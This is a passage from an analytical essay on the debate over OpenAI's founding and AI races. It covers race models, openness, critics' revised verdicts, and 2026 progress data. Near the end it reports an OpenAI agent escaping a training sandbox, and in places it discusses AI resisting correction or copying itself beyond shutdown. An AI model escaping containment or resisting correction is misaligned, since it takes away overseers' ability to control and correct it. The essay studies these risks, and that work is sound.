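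Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

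s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The second team can win only by cutting its safety level to just below s − Δ, which makes its chance of success about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The second team will therefore accept defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, as long as s is at most Δ/e. So the leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

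Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader has a capability of 0.9. If its closest rival is at 0.4, the lead is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the rival is at 0.8 and nothing else changes, the lead is only 0.1, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

Lower enmity lets the leader choose a higher level of safety, because the second team is less desperate to win. If e is 0.5, the same leads allow safety levels of 1 and 0.2.

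Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might randomly receive. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1. When μ = 2, the range of possible capabilities is twice the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
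| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they aren't forecasts. The more informative result is that extra teams make the race more dangerous, mainly because the top two are likely to be closer together.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has to choose its precautions for an average race. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

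As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because they make a weak team less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

Sharing research would plausibly narrow the differences in capability between teams, which is roughly what happens when μ falls, though the model does not include sharing itself. With two teams, full knowledge and an enmity of 1, lowering μ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This increase illustrates Bostrom's argument about openness. If enmity also fell because rivals trusted a laboratory that shared its work, some or all of the increase would disappear.

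### What the model leaves out

Teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't react to one another afterward. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that has gone far enough ahead of safety stops and waits. In between, either outcome is possible. So competition doesn't always lead firms to neglect safety, even when they care only about profit.

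Fudenberg and Koh also reached a different conclusion about information. A firm that can hide its progress for a while has more reason to break an informal truce, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a race with only one decision, a leader who knows that a rival is close can use that knowledge only to decide how many precautions to drop. When firms can keep adjusting, each can use what it knows about its rival's progress to check that the rival is still holding back. Real laboratories make many decisions over many years, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

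The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival, although human extinction may be far worse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in a model of two countries that can race or pause. If the countries think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each prefers to pause out of self-interest. Roussel and colleagues agreed with the older model that the temptation to race is strongest when the competitors are nearly equal.

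In the model, precautions always slow a team down and no government intervenes. One reader suggested to Armstrong, in LessWrong comments collected under *ai arms race*, that teams might need some kinds of safety to make an AI work in the real world, and that the model could include a regulator. If a self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians before anyone will buy it, competition will improve that kind of safety. Competition would do less to prevent a flaw that shows up only after the AI is in control.

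Real people may not behave like the model's teams either. In its formula for a fully informed race, the leader is careless because a rival is close, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that followers made unsafe choices because they were behind. A follower who catches up by taking such risks would also shorten the leader's lead, which in the model makes the leader less careful.

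### Which kinds of research to share

Bostrom thought that a laboratory could be open about some things and closed about others, so he judged each kind of openness separately.

Bostrom argued that publishing code and scientific ideas spreads useful technology in the short run but makes the race to develop advanced AI closer in the long run. He added that if advanced AI is far off, publishing ideas today does little harm, because they will have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could therefore start open and become closed later, as OpenAI's founders intended.

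Bostrom then argued that this plan undermined one of the main reasons for wanting openness, which was to prevent a monopoly. If a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". He also noted that closing might be harder than opening, in which case it would be better to start closed.

He treated shared data much like shared code, with the added problem of protecting people's privacy. But many data sets are useful for only one application, and researchers working on general methods can often use other data instead. Sharing these specialized data sets should do less to make the race closer.

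Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. It has little downside in the short run, and in the long run it lets outsiders find mistakes. Outside critics are especially useful because a team can fool itself about its AI's safety more easily than about its abilities. Outsiders may also be more willing than a developer's own staff to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it. He admitted that an unusually altruistic group might do better without outsiders, but warned that most groups would consider themselves exceptions.

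If developers are open about their systems' capabilities and what they expect next, other people can prepare, and a government can see when it might need to step in. Bostrom's verdict on this kind of openness was mixed, and he cited the 2013 race model against it, in which teams that know more about one another take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's result weakens the case against such openness, so it now looks better than he thought.

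**Goals and governance.** Bostrom generally welcomed openness about a project's aims, values and management. He thought projects with widely attractive goals would gain support. Competitors who expected to benefit from a rival's success, which the race model treats as lower enmity, would also have less reason to cut corners. He suggested that developers might own shares in one another, run joint projects or promise to collaborate.

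OpenAI's openness was a poor match for Bostrom's assessments. The founders were clear about their general goal, but they mostly promised to share papers and code, the kind of openness Bostrom thought most likely to cause trouble later. They published far less about how they would decide what to withhold or who would oversee them. In the *Global Policy* version, Bostrom recommended partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

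### Krakovna's compromise

In August 2016 Krakovna turned this analysis into a rough policy. In *Clopen AI*, whose title combines "closed" and "open", she agreed with Bostrom that developers should be open about strategic information, such as their forecasts, goals and ethics boards. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both very bad for technical information, and tried to divide it into further categories.

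She considered papers and data less dangerous than code. Researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network from its description, because the result depends on the hardware and on many settings that have to be tuned. But anyone with enough computing power could run a complete program for general AI, and if it misbehaved, it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down. Still, she thought withholding all code would be impractical, since researchers want recognition and need to check one another's results.

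Krakovna's most original proposal was to publish the part of the program that defines the AI's objective and keep secret the part that works out how to achieve it. The public could then check whether the objective represented society's values without being able to build the AI.

This works best if a person can read the objective. On Reddit, Sutskever had described a robot whose measure of success was a large neural network, and publishing a network like that would tell the public very little. A system may also learn to pursue something other than the objective its makers wrote down, as humans did when they invented contraception. Her distinction between papers and code also gives limited protection. Withholding the code delays a rival, who has to rebuild the program, but a well-funded team with good researchers can probably do that, and Alexander worried most about that kind of team.

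Krakovna acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to verify what a company was sharing or to enforce rules about sharing. She therefore asked the leading companies to write joint guidelines, which she thought had little downside. Unlike the founders' promises to be thoughtful, guidelines would at least have given outsiders something to compare OpenAI's decisions with.

### Present and future people

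People who agree about all the facts may still disagree about openness, because it helps some generations more than others. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the people alive die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, about that many people would lose their chance at a very long life with each year of delay.

Suppose that openness brings superintelligence forward by one year but adds one percentage point to the chance that it kills everyone. For people alive today, the two effects roughly cancel out. Future generations gain almost nothing if superintelligence arrives a year earlier, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Someone who counts future people equally with those alive today, and expects a great many of them, should therefore conclude that openness would do far more harm than good in this case.

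The same division affects how people judge a close race. Bostrom reasoned that an advanced civilization might have so many resources that even a small share would give a person nearly everything they could want, so getting some share would matter far more than getting a large one. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now might therefore accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster to avoid being shut out by a monopoly. Someone who gives equal weight to future people would usually put survival first, and Bostrom thought that, on this view, the political effects of a closer race were probably bad overall.

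OpenAI's founders wrote about benefiting humanity but didn't say how much weight they gave to future people. Their disagreement with Alexander may therefore have been partly about values, although both sides argued mainly about what AI would do.

### Hoffman on DeepMind's new rival

Bostrom had analyzed openness in general, but in 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman applied the worry about close races to OpenAI itself, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He was reacting partly to a recent grant to OpenAI from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with ties to effective altruism. The grant was the funder's largest to date and was made in return for a seat on OpenAI's board.

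Hoffman divided his argument by whether the research at OpenAI and DeepMind would lead toward superintelligence. If it would, he thought OpenAI's existence was harmful even if its staff were careful. DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else, so it could have taken its time when its work became dangerous. With a credible rival close behind, it would have to hurry. Hoffman wrote that this made DeepMind more dangerous, whatever one had thought of it before. Each laboratory might also trust itself more than the other and release an AI it wasn't sure about to prevent the other from going first. OpenAI would also help more competitors catch up by publishing its results.

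Hoffman thought the research probably would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he thought OpenAI did harm by attracting money and people that could have gone to MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. He expected donors and students to start seeing ordinary machine-learning research as AI safety.

He had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI-risk community. They had often tried to make the best case for it, but he hadn't found anyone who would say they personally thought OpenAI "as conceived was a good idea". This is only a report of private conversations, and people who disagreed with him may have been less eager to have them. Still, it contrasts sharply with the welcome MIRI published on launch day.

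The race model supports the first half of his argument, but only if DeepMind had no other close rival. In a race where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on the capability of the second-best team. If DeepMind's capability is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0.4 or below, a new laboratory at 0.8 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. If another laboratory is already at 0.8, the chance is 90% with or without the new one.

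Several commenters thought there had been other close rivals all along. One listed Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu, all older than OpenAI, and called the idea of a two-party race "a factually inaccurate premise". Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was starting but thought DeepMind had done far more to cause it than OpenAI had. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, before a huge audience in East Asia.

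A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that openness could make a race less intense. The commenter reasoned that developers who suspect others of working in secret have reason to do the same or to sabotage them, whereas one who publishes everything is clearly not planning a surprise takeover. Someone replied that a laboratory that gives away its technology also sets a new minimum that every competitor has to meet.

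### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who by then was working on alignment at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, gave the best answer. He accepted that N + 1 groups are harder to coordinate than N, other things being equal, although he thought Hoffman's post greatly overstated the effect. But the additional group might be unusually willing to cooperate, and he thought it nearly as plausible that a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer would improve coordination as harm it.

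Christiano then asked Hoffman to imagine being Musk and believing that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive. He asked whether Hoffman would still leave AI to them because another competitor makes things worse on average. If not, Christiano argued, the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI was more committed than the others to making AI go well, rather than over the number of competitors.

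The race model can be used to estimate how much a well-intentioned newcomer would have to improve relations to offset the risk it adds. With two fully informed teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 42%. A third team raises it to 53%. If the third team also reduced enmity among all three to about 0.7, the risk would return to 42%, and at an enmity of 0.5 it would be 32%. So Christiano's reply is coherent, but it depends on the newcomer making the whole field noticeably friendlier, and good intentions aren't enough for that if its rivals don't believe in them.

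There was little sign of that in OpenAI's first months. Musk's emails show that he distrusted DeepMind and wanted to outdo it, and Yudkowsky later claimed that OpenAI's launch had destroyed cooperation that might otherwise have been possible. But OpenAI and DeepMind published joint safety research in June 2017, and a reader linked to it below Hoffman's post as evidence against his argument.

Christiano also thought Hoffman was worrying too much about openness. He expected access to 2017's results to matter much less to future competitors than access to computers and skilled researchers, and he considered a monopoly on AI development extremely unlikely anyway. Sharing was meant to do other good things, such as improving the lives of existing people. He agreed that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem and wished OpenAI had explained itself differently. He also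 agreed that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time.

Other commenters told Hoffman that OpenAI was already much less open than its name suggested. He answered that people should still judge an organization by its public promises. He argued that something has gone badly wrong if a laboratory promises to do something that experts consider harmful and few of them complain in public. He gave private reassurances little weight compared with the incentives OpenAI had set up and the expectations it had created. He suggested that OpenAI first persuade Musk that its safety plan was more than AI for everybody, since Musk knew far more about the laboratory than Hoffman did and had more control over it.

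## How guarded the first judgments were, and how their authors revised them

Hoffman complained in 2017 that few people had criticized OpenAI in public. Most people who published an opinion, for or against, attached a condition to it.

| Date | Author | Verdict | Stated confidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | Conn, for FLI | None; reprinted the announcement | None | None |
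| 11 December 2015 | Soares, for MIRI | A welcome | "Optimistic" | OpenAI does alignment research as well as capabilities research |
| December 2015 | First commenter on LessWrong | Possibly harmful | "Might be counterproductive", after a harsher first version | Open research helps AI in general more than it helps safety |
| December 2015 | A hopeful LessWrong reader | Possibly very good | "Too early to tell" | The field lacks researchers more than money, and OpenAI listens to MIRI |
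| 17 December 2015 | Alexander | Against open release, though not against the laboratory | Firm about the argument, unsure what the founders knew | Takeoff is fast and AI is hard to control |
| December 2015 | Goertzel | "A Very Good Thing" | High | OpenAI stays open |
| 27 December 2015 | Krakovna, of FLI | Good for now, worrying later | "Seems clearly good", then "some concerns" | Someone notices when general AI is getting close |
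| 2016 | Bostrom | Openness good in the near term, mixed later; none on OpenAI itself | Tentative about the long term | How close together the leading developers are when advanced AI arrives |
| 2017 | Hoffman | Harmful | Firm | People can already do something about the risk |

Most of these conditions concerned the future, and nobody could check them in 2015. An author could therefore feel quite differently about OpenAI a few years later without retracting anything they had written. Goertzel still favored openness when he warned that OpenAI had made no long-term commitment to it.

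One LessWrong commenter gave no verdict but wrote, "The variance of outcomes over the next few decades just went way up," meaning that very good and very bad futures had both become more likely.

Other forum users were much blunter. One called sharing such technology with everybody "a terrible, terrible, terrible idea", and another blamed "billionaire arrogance", the belief that being rich proves you are clever. Unlike Soares, they presumably had no relationship with OpenAI to protect.

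### Soares's correction

In November 2021, Soares struck through the sentence in which he had called himself excited and optimistic about OpenAI. He added a note saying it was "potentially misleading" as a description of what he had thought at the time. MIRI still hosts the post with the note underneath.

Soares made two corrections. He remembered his mood as "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", but he had written the sentence entirely from the optimism. He had also hoped in print for alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research", which a reader could take to mean that he was looking forward to both. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organization, but that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too.

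Evidence from the time supports the second correction. When MIRI took questions in October 2016, Bensinger also described OpenAI as mainly a capabilities organization, so MIRI's staff held that view five years before Soares wrote the note.

He made the first correction from memory and marked it "IIRC" (if I recall correctly). He didn't say what the pessimism was about. The most likely candidates are Bensinger's 2016 worries about arms races and lost time, but Bensinger was speaking ten months after the launch, when MIRI had seen more of OpenAI.

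Soares left out his pessimism, which probably affected what other people thought. In the LessWrong thread about the launch, someone reported that he expected MIRI and OpenAI to collaborate. The reader who had found it ironic that MIRI was collecting small donations was reassured to hear that MIRI was "actively in touch with those guys". Some of these readers were deciding where to give money at the time, and Soares had told them only the encouraging part of his opinion.

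Soares's hope of working with Altman and Brockman explains the omission better than MIRI's fundraiser does. Public pessimism could have ruined any collaboration before it began. But he might have raised more money by sounding worried, because a careless OpenAI would have given donors more reason to support MIRI.

### Alexander's two texts

Alexander also revised his post "Should AI Be Open?", but without noting the changes. It survives in two versions, one on his blog and one on FLI's website, and FLI's appears to be the earlier. The first commenter on the blog quoted a sentence that begins "Wells' thesis was", but that wording now appears only in FLI's copy, and the blog has "Wells believed" instead. Alexander must have changed at least that sentence after the comment, and he probably made the other changes then or later.

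| Subject | Alexander, FLI's copy | Alexander, the blog |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will be slow and easy to control | "I think we live in a different world" | "But what if we don't live in a world" like that? |
| OpenAI's strategy if takeoff is fast | "Looks a lot more problematic" | "Stops being useful" |
| What open release risks | "Buggy superhuman AIs that doom everybody" | "Superhuman AIs that hurl everybody off cliffs" |
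| Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons | "More dangerous than nukes" | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| The inequality he makes fun of fearing | Rich people having "more power" | Rich people having "nicer things" |
| His feeling about the whole affair | "Terrified" | "Scared" |

The first change matters most. Alexander originally predicted that AI would pass from below human intelligence to above it "very quickly, very dangerously", and that people would struggle to control it unless they had prepared. In the revised text, he only asked readers to consider the possibility.

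This makes the essay harder to dismiss, because its argument against open release works even if the prediction is probably wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one in five chance of living in the dangerous world, and that open release would add ten percentage points to the risk of extinction there. Open release would then add two points to the overall risk, which is a large added risk to accept for protection against a monopoly.

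Alexander also removed several claims about how many people agreed with him. In FLI's copy, he wrote that "most of the people thinking about AI risk" believe there is a very good chance that powerful AIs won't be usable, and that a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem are assumptions that "a lot of people think make sense". Neither phrase is in the blog's text. The claims were weak evidence anyway, since people who think about AI risk mostly chose to because they were already worried.

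The change to "stops being useful" goes the other way, turning a comparison into a flat statement, though the new wording may just be more precise. In both versions Alexander gave the same reason, that there would be very little time between the first useful AI and the point when nobody really "has" the AIs any more. This explains why giving everyone an AI would bring no benefit, but he gives his reasons for thinking it would do harm elsewhere in the essay.

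Alexander's revision made his joke about inequality easier to defend, because rich people having nicer things is clearly a smaller problem than extinction. But it also made the joke less relevant, because the commenter Saul Degraw was worried about owners of AI using their political influence, which is closer to Alexander's original wording, "more power".

None of Alexander's edits changed the conclusion. Many look like ordinary polishing, and he didn't explain them, so they are weak evidence that he became less worried.

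### Yudkowsky's verdicts, 2021 to 2025

In FLI's copy, Alexander named Yudkowsky alongside Bostrom as someone who feared a hard takeoff. On the blog, the two names became "Bostrom et al". No public statement by Yudkowsky about OpenAI has turned up from that December, and MIRI's public response was the post by Soares.

His later verdicts were harsher than anything in the first table. In a 2021 Twitter thread about how much status billionaires deserve, he wrote that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought everything else its founders had done in their lives was "a rounding error" by comparison. He also believed the launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". People then debated that phrase on LessWrong in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*.

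Some participants there wondered whether he was serious. One guessed that he was at least half joking, but another thought he was describing how he saw things. A third objected that he was ranking one AI company above private spaceflight, self-driving cars and the leadership of Y Combinator.

The ranking follows from simple arithmetic if the launch affected humanity's survival at all. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point would kill 800,000 people on average, not counting future generations. But by the same arithmetic, the founders would be heroes if they had raised the chance by that much, so we can't tell from the size of the stakes whether OpenAI helped or hurt.

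The participants who discussed that question mostly disagreed about what would have happened without OpenAI. One doubted that developers would have cooperated for the next six years anyway. Another pointed out that humanity can only "kinda sorta cooperate" on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and thought AI would be harder because it was cheap to develop, moved quickly and gave the winner a large advantage. One of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded that an arms race might have been inevitable. This person also disliked the focus on OpenAI, and thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

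Yudkowsky gave a much fuller account in a 2023 podcast interview. He recalled a conference about the danger from AI that Musk had attended, which must be the one in Puerto Rico. He had hoped that powerful people would finally take the problem seriously, but the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He said he had cried late at night in 2015 and then gone back to work.

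In the interview, he also gave an argument against openness that goes further than Alexander's. He thought a safe AI would probably have to run under strict limits, such as a cap on how much computing it could use on a problem. Anyone who obtained a copy could remove those limits with a few edits, so openness would be dangerous even after researchers had learned to build a safe system.

In October 2025, Yudkowsky appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote the book with Soares, who had written MIRI's welcome to OpenAI ten years earlier. Big Think quotes Yudkowsky as calling the launch "the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this" in the interview.

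Yudkowsky's three statements agree, but he made the first more than five years after the launch. They also became more personal. In 2021 he described what the launch had done to the world, in 2023 how he had felt in 2015, and in 2025 what he had realized on one particular day.

Some of the 2023 account is also oversimplified. OpenAI launched eleven months after the conference, and Altman was still working out the plan with Musk in June, so it did not simply come out of the conference. Yudkowsky said that Musk had chosen openness so that friends would stop calling him a Luddite, but gave no evidence. In their emails, the founders discussed recruitment and their fear of DeepMind.

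Yudkowsky also compared OpenAI's plan to putting a demon-summoning circle in every household. "Demon" was Musk's word for AI, but the detail about households resembles Alexander's parable of the home-made bomb. Yudkowsky may have thought of that detail independently, or he may have mixed what he remembered with eight years of other people's arguments.

### Replies to the attacks

Several people thought that Yudkowsky's 2021 thread would do harm whether or not it was accurate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that the AI-risk community needed OpenAI's cooperation, and perhaps Musk's money. The commenter reasoned that a careful criticism loses about as much goodwill as a careless insult but is much more likely to achieve something, so critics who might give offense should do more research than usual before they speak.

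On LessWrong, someone worried that the thread would only make Musk more stubborn. Another participant replied that Musk had left OpenAI in 2018. One person opposed any public debate because they expected it to start a culture war and have no effect on OpenAI. Someone else answered that many people who cared about alignment read the site and might deal with OpenAI differently because of what they read there.

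The best reply to the case for silence came from a participant who had once kept quiet, acting as if "a benevolent conspiracy" were working out which conversations would influence AI for the better and trying not to get in its way. The participant had since come to doubt that any such group existed. People at different organizations also had no private forum with a lasting record, so they could reason together over several years only in a public one.

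Soares's doubts, for example, were no use to anyone outside MIRI until he published them in a post almost six years after OpenAI launched.

People who had worked at OpenAI had further reasons to be careful. One researcher who left for DeepMind in 2019 wrote that former insiders with a bad impression of OpenAI felt "constrained and conflicted" about saying so. An employee of more than five years supported public discussion but said the subject had often made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious". The best-informed critics may therefore be missing from the public record.

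Other people were silent because they had no complaint. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) appeals for "less vilification of OpenAI", arguing that vilifying companies makes them less forthright. It says that OpenAI had so far reduced the risk of extinction, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly made mistakes, which gave the public something concrete to argue about. It also says that OpenAI had behaved as it said it would, but expresses sympathy for people who had expected it to share either more or less than it did.

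That is a reasonable argument for fairness, but a weaker one for keeping quiet. A company may well tell its critics less if they treat it as an enemy. But the community was mostly polite in 2015, and the founders still didn't tell the public they expected to become less open.

### Public caution and later memory

Hassabis's email to Musk in January 2016 is the best evidence that people were more worried in private than in public. No AI-risk organization had publicly criticized OpenAI so directly. Hassabis was a competitor, but he wrote at the time, so hindsight could not have influenced him. Hoffman reported in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that nobody would personally defend the original plan. This is further evidence of private worry, though it dates from more than a year after the launch.

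Apart from the hope of collaboration, some people may have held back out of deference. A reader of Hoffman's essay thought Musk was "too high-status for people to feel comfortable" telling him he was wrong. Alexander was deferential even while attacking the plan. In FLI's copy he declined to claim he knew more than Altman about anything, and in the blog version he said the same of Musk.

Fear of ridicule probably mattered too. MIRI wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers, but another of Hoffman's readers reported that most of them regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks". Someone from a machine-learning start-up replied that colleagues there had taken the question seriously. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation in 2023, saying that AI had finally become powerful enough for him to say what he had long been thinking without baffling people.

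Much of the caution in December 2015 was surely sincere. OpenAI had published no research, and nobody outside it knew how its founders would behave. People who were pleased in 2015 and changed their minds later were not hiding doubts at the time. One of Hoffman's readers, for example, admitted to having "naively thought it was great news" at first, but later found it a much harder question.

Hindsight also makes early alarm easy to exaggerate. By the time Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about the launch in 2021, OpenAI had set up a for-profit company, released the language model GPT-3 and lost several of its best-known safety researchers. After that, someone who had felt both hope and fear in 2015 would naturally remember the fear better. Soares is the more convincing witness because he remembered both and warned that his memory might be wrong. Yudkowsky's dismay in 2015 is also quite believable,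 since he had warned about AI for years and openness did nothing to solve the problem he cared about. But without anything he wrote at the time, it is harder to accept that he gave up on humanity's survival on the day of the launch.

Other people also simplified the debate when they looked back on it. In the 2021 discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalled that Alexander and others had explained at the time why openness was a terrible idea, and offered to try to remember the post's title. The participant did not recall the conditions Alexander had attached to that judgment.

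In a 2023 essay about OpenAI, Alexander wrote that an AI race was the one thing "everyone was trying to avoid" in the early 2010s. A reader asked who "everyone" was, since it certainly wasn't the big technology companies or the universities. The reader wrote that people worried about AI risk greatly overrated how well known they had been, and that a knowledgeable fourth-year doctoral student had asked the reader only the previous June what alignment was.

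## The points of disagreement, checked against what happened

People wrote down enough of what they expected for us to compare it with what happened in the eleven years since December 2015. They disagreed about five questions. The table gives one clear statement from each side on each question, though few people took the same side on all five. The two statements on racing date from 2017.

| Question | Against OpenAI's plan | For it |
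|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI pass human ability? | Alexander: perhaps within a month | Hibbard: slowly, because computing and knowledge are scarce |
| Will its makers control it? | Alexander: a clever AI may resist correction | Sutskever: the problem needs solving, but it is a bit early |
| Should developers publish? | Alexander: the most careless person will run whatever they publish | Altman: everyone should have whatever OpenAI makes |
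| Will OpenAI worsen a race? | Hoffman: yes, because DeepMind will have to hurry | Christiano: perhaps not, if it is unusually willing to cooperate |
| Is concentrated power the main danger? | Alexander: no, extinction is far worse | Musk and Altman: one overwhelming AI is the thing to fear |

### Takeoff speed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Twenty months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested newer models on a set of tasks that included much longer ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the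 best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate it grows by about 21% a month, or tenfold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes three years. Alexander's hard takeoff took one month, so progress up to now looks much more like what Hibbard expected, but it is speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at around 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps that year. METR's newest figure is about 110 days.

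These numbers are rougher than they look, partly because METR had to estimate how long people would need for most of the new tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, which is what matters for takeoff speed, always changed by less than 10%.

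Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this can't explain why the time horizon has doubled faster since then.

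A more serious objection is that much real work has no answer a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) drew on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is weak evidence, but it matters because AI research is itself messy work.

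METR also tested some messy work. According to Faisal, it asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none good enough to use. Even so, the best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

A hard takeoff would most likely come from AI that improves AI. METR looked for signs of this inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

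Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The question would be much easier to settle if the leading laboratories regularly published how long a research task their own models can handle. If the doubling time for task length kept shrinking as AI took over more of the research, that would favor Alexander, while a steady doubling time would favor Hibbard.

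### The Riemann hypothesis

In the blog version of Alexander's essay, the AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and a month later it has "proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun". The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers the next day. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (Euronews, 2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence was beginning.

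The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about takeoff speed, because AI was already well beyond the level of a cow a month earlier. In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) called the result "an incredible accomplishment". Claude also had human help with the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

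Alexander also put animals and people on a single scale of intelligence, and current AI doesn't fit on one. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI can therefore help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be worse than a typical colleague at an ordinary job. But steady progress until now doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, and Alexander expected AI to look unimpressive for most of its climb up the scale.

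### Control

In September 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI escaped from a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain a model's actions. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The escape counts against the view that machines will behave well once they are smart enough to understand what people want. An agent that can get out of a sandbox can probably also work out that its makers wanted it to stay inside. But the escape is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that a clever AI will fight attempts to correct it. An agent may break out because it has goals of its own, or because it is persistently pursuing its assigned task and finds a gap. Both are dangerous, but the second may be easier to fix. OpenAI also noticed the escape and was able to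 stop work.

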